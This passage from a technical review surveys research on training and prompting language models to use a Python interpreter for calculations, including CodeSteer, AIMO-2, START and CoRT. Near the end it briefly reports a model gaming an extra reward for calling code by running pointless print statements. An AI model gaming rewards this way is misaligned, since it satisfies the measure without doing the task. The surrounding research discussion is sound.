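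GPT-4o was able to write the search. With the AutoGen prompt joined to the question, it used code for every puzzle and solved 88%. That prompt asks the model to explain its plan, make clear which steps use code, and verify its answer. GPT-4o's overall use of code was 63.2% when this text was joined to the question, but 6.6% when it was in the system prompt, the same as with no prompt. This is discouraging because developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, although AutoGen's text only suggests using code in certain cases and does not require it.

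Text-like code is less of a risk in plain arithmetic, because the shortest program for multiplying two numbers is the multiplication itself. The risk grows when the model has to devise a method. Even code that does real computation can represent the question incorrectly, as the PAL experiments showed. In one date problem, Jane left her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed, and the question asks for the date one year ago. GPT-4o solved it in prose, but its program subtracted a year from the computer's current date and ignored the 176 days. On such problems, GPT-4o was right 88% of the time in text and 64% in code.

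### Three remedies

Chen and colleagues scored each method by dividing its result on each task by the best result any method achieved on that task, then averaging across tasks. Averaged over the six models, simply telling the model to use code scored 77.2, compared with 73.9 for telling it to use text and 72.8 for giving it only the question.

The first remedy was to connect the interpreter and add the order to use code. This raised GPT-4o from 84% to 100% on multiplication, removing the errors in the middle, and from 18% to 63% on Game 24. Its average rose only from 83.5 to 85.7, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 80.8 to 79.0 and GPT-3.5's from 64.5 to 58.5. Over the 12 tasks with a breakdown, the order roughly doubled GPT-4o's use of code, from 42% to 85%. GPT-4o therefore obeyed the order less often with the interpreter than without it, and on logical deduction it still answered in text 42%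 of the time.

The second remedy had the model answer once in text and once in code, then compare the two answers and write a final one. It had the best average, 79.5, but used about 3,700 tokens per question, compared with about 680 for the simple order. It is also no use to a developer who wants no in-text arithmetic, because the model still works out one of the answers in text.

The third was the confidence rating described above. It helped GPT-4o, which averaged 86.9, but the average across all six models was 69.4, lower than with the question alone. The weaker models were poor judges of which method would work.

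### Follow-up work: training the choice

All six models are now obsolete, so tests of when 2026 models call a calculator are better evidence of current behaviour. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, includes an example in which GPT-5.4 looked at the first 40 lines of a file and then used Python to get the right answer. The smaller Gemma 3 27B read the file into its context and answered incorrectly.

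In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether fine-tuning could improve the choice between code and text. They left GPT-4o unchanged and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to instruct it to use one or the other. After each answer, the small model either accepts it or sends new guidance, for up to five rounds. They trained the small model by supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 example dialogues, then on 5,500 pairs of instructions in which one had led to better results than the other.

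Two checkers help the small model. One prompts GPT-4o to write code that tests its own answer. The other is a script for catching text-like code. It searches the program for loops, searches and permutations and scores its complexity, so that the small model can prompt GPT-4o for a real algorithm if it has only written down a guess.

On 37 tasks, the system raised GPT-4o's average from 53.3 to 86.4, and on the nine tasks left out of the training, from 34.5 to 81.3. Removing the complexity checker lowered the overall average to 77.3. Part of the gain came from the extra rounds. A version of the small model trained to choose once between code and text, with no further guidance, reached 77.9, while telling GPT-4o to reason and then always write code gave 69.6. Learning when to use code was worth about eight points, and the full system added a similar amount. On multiplication, though, telling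 GPT-4o to always write code still did better, with 100% compared with 95%.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the model that solves the problems. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 6,500 worked dialogues from GPT-4o, all with correct answers, then used reinforcement learning. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 37 tasks it was not trained on.

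| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 44.1 |
| Interpreter, no further training | 44.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6 |
| After staged reinforcement learning instead | 72.4 |

Before training, the interpreter made almost no difference. The model trained in stages scored slightly higher than GPT-4o with its own interpreter, which reached 70.9%. Staging worked better because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question, and the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated the share *p* of attempts that succeed on each question and started training with the questions where 4*p*(1 − *p*) was highest. This value is 1 for a question solved half the time and 0.19 for one solved once in 20 attempts.

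Better use of code seems to account for part of the improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less when it was fine-tuned on the same number of examples in text alone or code alone. Reinforcement learning also made the model write more code to check its earlier answers. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found the same link across several models, where the stronger ones checked more and backtracked more often after failed attempts.

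None of this shows that training made the model more obedient. The standard prompt in *R1-Code-Interpreter* only permitted code, saying that the model "can generate python code", and the reward depended mainly on the final answer, with small adjustments for format and length. A model trained this way learns when code helps it get the right answer, and a developer's order may or may not change when it uses code. The paper's appendix has an example from GPT-5, a much stronger model. When told to use code, GPT-5 wrote a program that gave the correct solution, but then answered with a wrong result it had reached by reasoning in text.

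## DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B: reasoning models that could not be prompted into using code

GPT-4o nearly always wrote some code when told to, even if the code contributed little to the solution. In early 2025, a team at the chip company NVIDIA could not get two strong reasoning models to solve problems with code, either by instructing them or by showing them examples. The models were DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both of which have openly available weights.

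The team wanted the code for a competition, the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, more than 2,200 teams entered models that had to solve 50 national olympiad-level problems within five hours. NVIDIA's entry won with 34 correct answers. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it, including the training that finally got a reasoning model to write code.

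### Instructions and examples both failed

Moshkov and colleagues had already used DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to generate 3.2 million solutions in prose. They also wanted solutions that used tool-integrated reasoning, because a program can search thousands of cases or solve an equation numerically. They tried asking the models for these directly and putting worked examples in the prompt, but neither worked.

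In 2022, worked examples were enough to get Codex, a much weaker model, to follow the pattern of PAL's programs. A lack of programming skill probably does not explain the failure in 2025, since QwQ-32B wrote useful code after a little extra training.

Moshkov and colleagues mention the failure only briefly, without giving the prompts, the number of problems they tried or the share of responses that contained code. The models may therefore have sometimes written code, even though they did not produce usable solutions with it on request.

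The team hypothesized that extensive training on reasoning tasks had made it hard for the models to depart from their usual solution format, and that the models had also had little training in following instructions. The first cause alone might not stop a model from following instructions on other matters, but the second would lead it to ignore many kinds of instruction.

### LIMO-Qwen-32B: code in about half the problems

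Moshkov and colleagues therefore looked for a model that could reason at length but had received much less of this training. They chose LIMO-Qwen-32B, which Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made in *LIMO* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on just 817 problems with carefully chosen long solutions. This raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, from 16.5% to 57.1%. Moshkov and colleagues thought that so few examples might add long reasoning without damaging the original model's ability to follow instructions.

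The prompt contained no worked examples. It included a short list of instructions that the model "MUST strictly follow", starting with "For each step requiring complex calculation write Python code." For about half the problems, the model's solution included at least one block of Python.

Some of the other half still followed the instruction, because the word "complex" leaves the model to judge which steps need code. Some competition problems involve almost no calculation, so a model can solve them without code and still obey. One problem in the team's collection is to find how many nine-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 9 once are prime. The digits always add up to 45, so every such number is divisible by 9 and the answer is zero.

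However, the same prompt ends by asking the model to solve the problem "using Python code for the calculations", with no mention of complexity, so any calculation done in prose violates the instruction. Moshkov and colleagues did not check how much difficult arithmetic the solutions without code contained, so their figure measures how often the model wrote code rather than how often it followed the prompt.

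They also don't report testing the prompt on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training on the 817 examples had already made the model less likely to obey it.

When LIMO-Qwen-32B did write code, the code was often irrelevant or only checked calculations that the model had already done in prose. In the paper's example of such redundant code, a model writes that 5 and 13 are both prime, so their greatest common divisor should be 1. It then computes the divisor in Python "just to be thorough" and gets 1.

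LIMO's training may have encouraged this habit, since Ye and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with very frequent checks of their own steps. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a case of the same habit in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which used Python to confirm its own reasoning instead of to solve the problem.

### Was heavy reasoning training to blame?

Other experiments give the hypothesis mixed support. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a script could check, such as to use no commas, answer in Chinese or end with a set phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in 50.7% of its responses, and QwQ-32B did so in 40.2%. Reasoning models also did worse on two general tests of instruction-following than ordinary instruction-following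 models built from the same base, which supports the idea that reasoning training can weaken obedience.

The amount of such training doesn't reliably predict obedience, though. s1-32B was also fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, but it followed all the instructions in only 21.0% of its responses, about half QwQ-32B's rate. If light training reliably preserved obedience, s1-32B should have done better than QwQ-32B. The comparison is inconclusive because Fu and colleagues tested neither LIMO-Qwen-32B nor the full DeepSeek-R1, and their instructions were about the form of the response, not how to solve the problem.

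QwQ-32B's result suggests that the more likely half of the hypothesis is a fixed way of solving problems, not a general inability to follow instructions, because the model could follow a fair number of instructions about how its response should look. A fixed way of solving problems would also explain why a hint placed inside the reasoning, the approach in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), can succeed where a prompt fails.

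Chen and colleagues found something similar in *R1-Code-Interpreter* when they compared models to start training from. General Qwen2.5 models did better than models of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its solutions), both before and after fine-tuning on code. The gap was particularly clear when the models had to solve tasks by writing code. However, these scores measure how well the models solved the tasks, and a model can write code whenever asked and still score badly.

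### Sorting calculation from verification

Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA had LIMO-Qwen-32B write 1.2 million solutions and wanted to keep only those in which the code was useful. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a classifier, giving it each block of code with the surrounding text and having it answer two questions about the block.

**Does the code calculate something new?** The classifier distinguishes verification from novel calculation, and must label uncertain cases as verification. Its prompt includes worked examples. In one, a model has already found in prose that the last three digits of 7⁹⁹⁹ are 143 when it runs `pow(7, 999, 1000)`, so the code is verification. In another, a model needs the number of ways to choose 5 items from 51. It writes out the formula without evaluating it, then runs `math.comb(51, 5)`, so the code is a novel calculation.

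Sometimes only the text after the code shows that the code was a check. In a third example, a program computes a volume of about 116.24 cubic feet, and the model then writes that this matches the 37π it had already found without code.

The classifier rates the code's contribution as trivial if a person could easily do the calculation by hand, moderate if doing so would be tedious and error-prone, and significant if it would be practically impossible. Solving a simple quadratic equation counts as trivial, and solving four linear equations with four unknowns counts as moderate. Finding the shortest route through 11 cities by checking all 3,628,800 possibilities counts as significant.

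The team kept a solution if at least one code block was both novel and significant, or if more than half of its code blocks were novel and moderately significant. It removed solutions that had a wrong final answer, no code or more than two code blocks. About 15,000 solutions remained, or one in 80.

These rules suited a competition, but they would not teach a model to leave all its arithmetic to code. The classifier's prompt gives "doing arithmetic" as an example of a trivial use. If a solution sent 4,817 × 396 to Python and contained no other calculation, it would fully follow an instruction to do no arithmetic in text, but the filter would still remove it. A solution with a page of sums in prose and one large search in code would pass.

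The labels also don't record whether the model used the code's output. In the classifier's example about the 11 cities, the program prints a shortest distance of 251 and the text after it gives 291, but the example still labels the code significant. In the real data, removing solutions with wrong answers would have caught most mistakes of this kind.

### From 15,000 solutions to 1.7 million

Moshkov and colleagues then used the small set of good solutions to produce a much larger one:

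1. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on the 15,000 solutions, going through the set seven times.
2. The fine-tuned QwQ-32B wrote 700,000 new solutions. After removing those with wrong answers or no code, the team had 260,000.
3. The team used QwQ-32B's solutions to train a 14-billion-parameter model that had previously learned only from prose solutions. This model wrote the last batch, and filtering left a final set of 1.7 million.

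In the second step, 260,000 of the fine-tuned QwQ-32B's 700,000 solutions had both code and a correct answer. At least 37% of its solutions therefore contained code, and the true share was probably higher, since some of the rejected solutions must have contained code as well. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples had made QwQ-32B use code, which prompting had failed to do, so the model had been capable of reasoning with code all along.

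As with ToRA, every training solution contained code, so QwQ-32B may have learned to write code every time. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had become better at following instructions.

In the later rounds, the team stopped filtering by novelty and significance because the filter made the models less accurate. Many of the 1.7 million solutions may therefore contain code that only checks sums done in prose. Without the filter, training did less to discourage the models from doing arithmetic in text.

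A later NVIDIA team with some of the same members did not need the first round of this process. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to solve problems both with and without Python. After removing wrong answers, they had about 3.9 million solutions from the setting with Python and 3.6 million from the setting without it. They report that the model called Python extensively. So by December 2025, at least one open reasoning model could be prompted into using code, unlike DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in the team's earlier work.

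### A different prompt for each mode

The final OpenMath-Nemotron models range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The team trained them on 3.2 million prose solutions, 1.7 million solutions with code, and 566,000 examples of choosing the best of several solutions. Each task had its own prompt. The prose prompt contained only an instruction to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. The code prompt contained an instruction to combine reasoning with Python, and the number of times the model "may" run code.

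The prose and code solutions came from the same collection of problems, so the model had to use the prompt, rather than the problem, to match the examples' choice of prose or code. MAmmoTH's training used a trigger phrase in a similar way in 2023. Moshkov and colleagues report that changing the prompt switches the final models between prose and code.

The model that won the competition could not switch in this way. It was an earlier 14-billion-parameter version, which the team trained on 2.2 million prose solutions and then, for only 400 steps, on the 15,000 solutions with code. Finally, the team averaged the parameters from before and after the training on code.

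The contrast between the two models fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an instruction when the examples tie the behaviour to the prompt. The comparison isn't controlled, because the final models were also trained on more than 100 times as many solutions with code, and the team did not average them with a prose-only version. A fair test would compare two models trained on the same solutions, one with a separate prompt for each mode and one with a single prompt for both.

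Like the MAmmoTH results, those from Moshkov and colleagues do not show what share of responses contained code under each prompt, or whether a developer's own wording would work as well. The code prompt used in training also only permits the model to use code, so a response without code would not violate it.

### A limit on code runs, stated in the prompt

The number of code runs is a better test of whether training can make a model follow the details of a prompt. For each problem, the team included a random limit of one to eight runs in the prompt. After each run, the software added a notice with the number of runs left. When none were left, it added an instruction to continue by reasoning alone. The team removed every solution in which the model tried to exceed the limit.

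The random choice matters because it makes the limit independent of the problem. Suppose that every limit from one to eight is equally likely and that a model ignores the number and always attempts *k* runs. Its solution survives if the limit is at least *k*, which happens with probability (9 − *k*)/8. This probability falls from 1 for a solution with one run to 1/8 for a solution with eight. Surviving solutions with *k* runs appear only with prompts that allow at least *k*, so a model trained on them can learn that the number in the prompt matters. If the limit had always been eight, the model could have learned to stop at eight while ignoring the prompt.

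By the same calculation, a model that never runs code more than once satisfies every limit. This is a weakness of the filter, because it favours solutions that use little code as well as solutions that follow the limit.

Moshkov and colleagues report that the model learned to follow the limit and often mentioned the notice in its reasoning. In one example, it uses its last run to solve two equations numerically, writes that it has reached the limit, and then examines the result in prose. They don't report how often the model exceeded the limit after training. The notice after each run may have mattered more than the number in the original prompt, since it repeated the limit at the point where the model could write more code.

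A ban on in-text arithmetic would be harder to teach in this way. Software can count code runs exactly, but finding every sum in a long chain of thought requires another model to read it. In principle, a developer could include the ban in only some prompts and remove the solutions that break it. The NVIDIA classifier would not be enough, because it evaluates only the code and its result.

### Accuracy with and without code

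The table compares the final models in their two modes. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of single attempts that were correct on the 2025 AIME and on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) of 2024 and 2025. The last two give the percentage of attempts on these problems and the 2024 AIME that did not reach a final answer within about 32,000 tokens.

| Model size | AIME, prose | AIME, code | HMMT, prose | HMMT, code | Unfinished, prose | Unfinished, code |
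|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 37.2 | 2.2 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 61.2 | 57.5 | 49.7 | 54.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.0 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 32 billion | 62.5 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 59.7 | – | – |

Only the largest model did better with code on both sets of problems. The smallest did worse on both, mainly because two fifths of its attempts with code never reached an answer. Moshkov and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less consistent at using tools effectively.

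The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, often did well with code when it finished. When the team took the most common answer from 64 attempts, so that unfinished attempts hardly mattered, the model scored 60.7% on the HMMT problems with code and 53.6% with prose. A product that makes only one attempt at each question would not get this benefit, so its developer would have to accept lower accuracy to use code with this model.

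For the competition, the team had to balance accuracy against time. It tried several ways of merging the models from before and after training on code. A simple weighted average of their parameters worked best, with a weight of 0.3 for the earlier model and 0.7 for the later one. The next table gives accuracy by majority vote over 16 attempts, and the average length and number of code runs per solution.

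| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose model | 62.9 | 11,203 | – |
| Code model | 66.8 | 15,834 | 2.73 |
| Merged model | 69.1 | 12,489 | 0.85 |

The merged model ran code less than a third as often as the code model, but it was more accurate and its solutions were about a fifth shorter, which suited a competition with a five-hour limit. It averaged 0.85 code runs per solution, so at least 15% of its solutions ran no code. A developer who wanted every calculation done in code would probably have been better off with the unmerged code model, despite its lower score.

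## START and CoRT: a hint placed inside the model's own reasoning

Moshkov and colleagues got QwQ-32B to write code by training it on another model's solutions. In START (March 2025) and CoRT (June 2025, revised that October), Chengpeng Li and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities got reasoning models to write code before any training, by inserting a suggestion into the chain of thought as if the model had written it. In both studies, they then trained the model on the resulting solutions so that it would write code without help.

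### Why the prompt did not reach the reasoning

In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) first tried three kinds of prompt: a one-sentence request to combine reasoning with programs, detailed instructions for using the tool, and worked examples. None of these prompts got DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini or QwQ-32B-Preview (an early release of QwQ-32B) to call Python during a long chain of thought. Like the NVIDIA team, the researchers suspected that training focused on solving problems had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions.

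Other experiments suggest a more specific cause, which is that an instruction in the prompt may affect only a reasoning model's final answer and not the chain of thought it writes first. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told open models to start their reasoning with a set sentence. On 198 science questions, only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and only slightly more. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-14B tended to put the sentence at the start of the answer instead.

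Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, found the same with code. They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that asked for tool use, and the models called Python only outside their reasoning. They think this is because models learn tool use and long reasoning from separate training data. Code in the answer comes too late for a developer who wants no in-text arithmetic, because the model has already done the sums in its reasoning.

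A hint inside the reasoning avoids this problem. A language model continues the text it is given, so a sentence inserted in the chain of thought works like a step the model has already taken. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that this also works for general instructions. Changing reminders such as "Ensure the answer..." to "I should ensure the answer..." and putting them at the start of the reasoning consistently improved instruction-following. The method requires write access to the chain of thought, which developers have with open-weight models but usually not with models whose reasoning is hidden.

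### START: hints after "Wait" and "Alternatively"

Li, Xue and colleagues wrote a small library of hints. The mathematics hints are suggestions to use Python for complex calculations, for checking the approach or the logic, or for trying another method. The programming hints are suggestions to run a draft program on the examples in the question. They inserted the mathematics hints at random after words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a point where the model questions its reasoning or looks for another approach. They also put hints at the end of the chain of thought.

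They report that the model wrote Python code after every hint. This was almost guaranteed, because the mathematics hints ended with the marker that opens a Python block. The model therefore resumed inside the code block, much as Haiku did when Kutakh began its responses with `def solution():`. The result shows that the model could write code mid-reasoning, but doesn't show whether it would do so when asked.

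Placing the hint at the end of the chain of thought also encouraged the model to write code that checks its work. By then the model has finished its arithmetic, and the first hint the team inserted there was to use Python "to check if my approach is correct".

The team turned the hinted solutions into training data in three steps:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview tried about 40,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 programming problems, with and without hints. The team kept about 12,000 solutions to problems that the model had solved only with hints.
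2. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions to produce START-0, which could call Python without hints.
3. START-0 tried every problem 16 times. The team kept at most one solution per problem, about 50,000 in all, and fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B-Preview on them to produce START.

Like Toolformer's filter, the first step kept code only where it made a difference, rather than teaching the model to use code for every calculation.

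The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four sets of competition and school mathematics. For the prose version, the team fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview on its own prose solutions to the same training problems. For the hinted version, they added three hints, one after another, at the end of the model's reasoning, without fine-tuning it.

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | Trained on prose | Hints, no training | START |
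|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 94.4 |

Training on prose changed little, so most of START's gain probably came from using Python rather than from extra practice. The evidence that fine-tuning works better than hints alone is weaker. START did better on three of the tests, but the model without fine-tuning did better on AIME 2025 when given three hints. The tests are also small, so the 16.7-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to five problems out of 30.

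START's recipe worked less well when Li, Xu and colleagues repeated it on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with 2,795 difficult training problems. The model went from running no code to running it about 15 times per solution on AIME 2024, but its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, so the number of code runs was a poor measure of whether the training had worked. They found that the model used code rigidly, in ways that added little to its reasoning or misdirected it. Their training set was far smaller than START's, which may explain part of the drop.

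### One sentence at the start of R1's reasoning

CoRT, short for Code-Optimized Reasoning Training, started with a simpler hint. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a long prompt that asked for both reasoning and Python. They also added a sentence directly after the marker that opens R1's reasoning, proposing to solve the problem step by step "using multiple python code calls". This method, which they call prompt-hint, raised the share of solutions with code from 50% to 90% on 100 problems.

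Unlike START's hints, this sentence did not open a code block, so R1 could still have continued in prose. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence that a hint changes what a model does, although it shows only that the solutions contained code.

The starting figure of 50% means that R1 wrote code for half the problems with the prompt alone. The first version of the paper, *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes the probability of code before the hint as relatively low. The 100 problems came from *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), which had also used prompting to produce solutions with code. Prompts alone could therefore get R1 to write code some of the time, and how well they worked may have depended on their wording and on what each team counted as success.

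DeepSeek itself later wrote a system prompt for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that told the model to make several tool calls within its reasoning. The model did this only occasionally, but often enough that reinforcement learning could strengthen the behavior.

### Delayed computation and distrust of results

Li, Tang and colleagues found two faults in the solutions that R1 wrote with the simple hint. In the first, which they call delayed code computation, the model works through a complex calculation in text and only then writes code to check it. In the second, which they call code result distrust, the model receives Python's output and then recalculates it in text.

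R1's prompt included an instruction to use Python for calculations "that would be cumbersome by hand". Delayed computation breaks that instruction even though the response contains code. Short sums in prose are allowed, because the prompt contained no ban on in-text arithmetic.

One of START's published solutions shows how checking code's answer by hand can introduce errors. The problem asks for the smallest prime *p* such that *p*² divides *n*⁴ + 1 for some whole number *n*, and then for the smallest *m* such that the same *p*² divides *m*⁴ + 1. START's program correctly returned 17 and 110. START then checked by hand whether 17², or 289, divides 110⁴ + 1, which is 146,410,001. It tried 506,613 as the quotient, multiplied back and got a number that was 1,156 too large. It wrote that 289 was not a divisor and that the code might be wrong, but 1,156 is 4 × 289, so 289 does divide 146,410,001.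 After several more paragraphs of arithmetic, START returned to 110.

Here the distrust only wasted tokens, but models sometimes reject a correct output and never return to it. Later models also kept rechecking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated its own checks so often that it frequently ran out of context on long tasks.

### Hint-engineering

To remove these faults, Li, Tang and colleagues had a person correct R1's reasoning while it was still under way, a method they call hint-engineering:

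1. R1 writes a solution, and an annotator reads it to find where it goes wrong.
2. If R1 has started a complex calculation by hand, the annotator inserts a hint at that point: "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning". The opening of a Python block follows.
3. If R1 has started to recheck Python's output, the annotator inserts "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations".
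4. R1 continues from the hint, and the annotator reads the new version. They repeat this until the solution is acceptable or the effort allowed for it runs out.

In one competition problem, about two solids whose faces are identical rhombuses, R1 calculated the two volumes at length in text when given only the simple hint. In the corrected version, one hint led R1 to calculate the volumes in Python, which returned 63√2/2 and 31√2, and another kept it from rechecking them. The two hints reduced the output by about 5,000 tokens, and the answer was still correct.

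The team tried to have language models place the hints, but the placement was not precise enough, so they placed the hints by hand for 30 problems from AIME exams before 2024.

The hint against doubting Python needs care, because a program can calculate exactly and still solve the wrong problem. Li, Tang and colleagues discouraged only rechecks of the arithmetic and left R1 free to question the code's logic. Models can also trust the tool too much. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found that models with a code interpreter often used its output as a substitute for reasoning. Their answers were more accurate, but their arguments were less coherent. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, added a hint to trust the output only when the model wrote the code with high confidence, which raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

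### What the 30 samples changed

Li, Tang and colleagues used the 30 solutions to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The fine-tuned model then tried 820 more problems several times each. The team removed solutions with wrong answers, delayed computation or distrust, and added the rest to the original 30 for a training set of 830. For comparison, they trained another copy on 800 solutions that R1 had written with only the simple hint. The table gives accuracy in percent.

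| Version | Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prose | – | 72.9 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| Hint-engineering, handmade only | 30 | 72.1 | 60.2 | 77.8 |
| Hint-engineering, after filtering | 830 | 76.7 | 67.1 | 81.3 |
| Simple hint | 800 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 81.8 |

The 30 handmade solutions barely changed average accuracy, but they cut token use by about 30%. Almost all of the four-point gain in accuracy came after the model also trained on the filtered solutions. That gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), while the reduction in tokens, 36.3% by then, was highly significant. The simple hint led to slightly higher accuracy without any handmade solutions.

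A few examples can change how a model approaches problems, at least when training repeats them 40 times and the model already knows how to write Python. The evidence about how they affect its success at solving problems is much weaker, because all 30 problems came from the same competition exam and another 30 might have given a different result.

The new habit carried over to chemistry. On a set of chemistry questions, the model trained on 830 solutions used RDKit in 81.3% of cases, although this Python chemistry library appeared nowhere in its training examples or prompts. Its accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 40.6% for the original model, which never used RDKit.

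As with ToRA, the model may have learned to use Python regardless of the prompt, since no training set paired a request for prose with a solution in prose. The examples also did not teach it to leave all arithmetic to code. In one of the 30 examples, a program finds the answer 797, and the solution then confirms it in prose by working through the remainders of 2⁷⁹⁷ and 5⁷⁹⁷.

### Calculation or verification?

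Li, Tang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 label each code block as calculation or verification. Verification made up 68.2% of the blocks from the model trained with the simple hint and 48.9% of those from the model trained on the 830 solutions.

A few paragraphs later, the paper also gives 82.4% for the simple hint, without explanation. *CoRT*, the June version, contains the same two figures. The share of code used for verification fell by about 19 or 33 points, depending on which figure is right. Either way, close to half of the improved model's code still checked results the model had already reached in text.

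The two models' solutions to one problem illustrate the difference. The problem is to find which rectangular box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23 has the longest diagonal. The model trained with the simple hint found the dimensions, 2, 2 and 23/4, in prose and then used Python to confirm the area and volume. The hint-engineered model reduced the problem to the equation *a*³ − 27*a* + 46 = 0 and wrote calculation code in Python to solve it. It then ran a numerical search to confirm the answer, but this was a weak check because the search started from the dimensions it had just found.

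It is hard to say how much of the fall in verification came from the hints, because the team measured it only after filtering out solutions with the faults that the hints were meant to correct. The hints must have contributed something, since the filter could only choose among solutions that the hint-trained model wrote. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to label the code of the model trained on 30 solutions alone, or apply the same filter to solutions written with the simple hint.

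A model that devotes a smaller share of its code to verification may still verify more often. Li, Tang and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on solutions from the two larger models. At the start of reinforcement learning, the small hint-engineered model wrote 4.4 code blocks per response and the small simple-hint model wrote 1.9. If the larger models' shares carried over, the hint-engineered model wrote about 2.2 blocks each for calculation and verification, while the simple-hint model wrote about 0.6 for calculation and 1.3 for verification. The hint-engineered model would then have done more of its calculation in code and also checked more often.

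Leaving more of the calculation to code did not make the larger model more accurate, since the two versions were half a point apart on average. The hint-engineered version was still preferable for developers who wanted shorter solutions or wanted code to do more of the arithmetic.

### A penalty for code that fails

Li, Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the small models, because they did not have the computing power to do it with the large ones. They added a penalty to discourage endless loops of failing code. The reward was

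R = Rₐ + ωR꜀,

where Rₐ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R꜀ is −1 if every code block in the response fails to run, and 0 otherwise. With ω = 0.1, a correct answer earns 1, or 0.9 if all its code failed, and a wrong answer earns 0 or −0.1.

The penalty matters most on hard problems. The team trained on problems that a model had solved once in eight attempts, and had the model try each one eight times. If every attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight fail about 34% of the time. When that happens, the answers give the model nothing to learn from, but the penalty still separates attempts in which all the code failed from the rest.

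On AIME 2024, the penalty raised the best accuracy during training from 37.9% to 43.1% for the simple-hint model and from 38.3% to 41.0% for the hint-engineered one. With ω = 0.5, training became unstable, and accuracy reached 41.4% before dropping sharply. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty discourages the model from experimenting with code.

The formula supports this explanation, because it never penalises a response with no code. Suppose a model writes one code block, which fails 22% of the time, close to the rate for the simple-hint model. The penalty then lowers the reward by an average of 0.022 when ω is 0.1 and 0.11 when ω is 0.5. For code to increase the average reward, it has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.2 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. A large enough penalty would train the model to go back to doing arithmetic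 in text.

The experiment does not establish that this happened. The run with the larger penalty started from a different fine-tuned model, so the penalty may not have caused the instability. With the smaller penalty, the models did not use code less often, and the share of the hint-engineered model's responses that contained code rose from 86% to more than 95%.

Rewarding code directly has a different weakness. When Li, Xu and colleagues tested an extra reward for calling code early, the model often ran pointless code, such as a single print statement, to collect it.

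## Models trained by reinforcement learning to call code, and the results they overrule

The CoRT team used reinforcement learning only on small models that had already learned from examples to write code. Other teams made reinforcement learning the main stage of training and connected their models to an interpreter. These models learned to write code for nearly every problem, but some still gave answers that contradicted the code's output.

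### Training with a live interpreter

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, started from Qwen2.5-Math base models, which had not yet been trained on example responses. Every training prompt asked the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs" and gave one of 28,740 competition problems. Each step of training then worked as follows:

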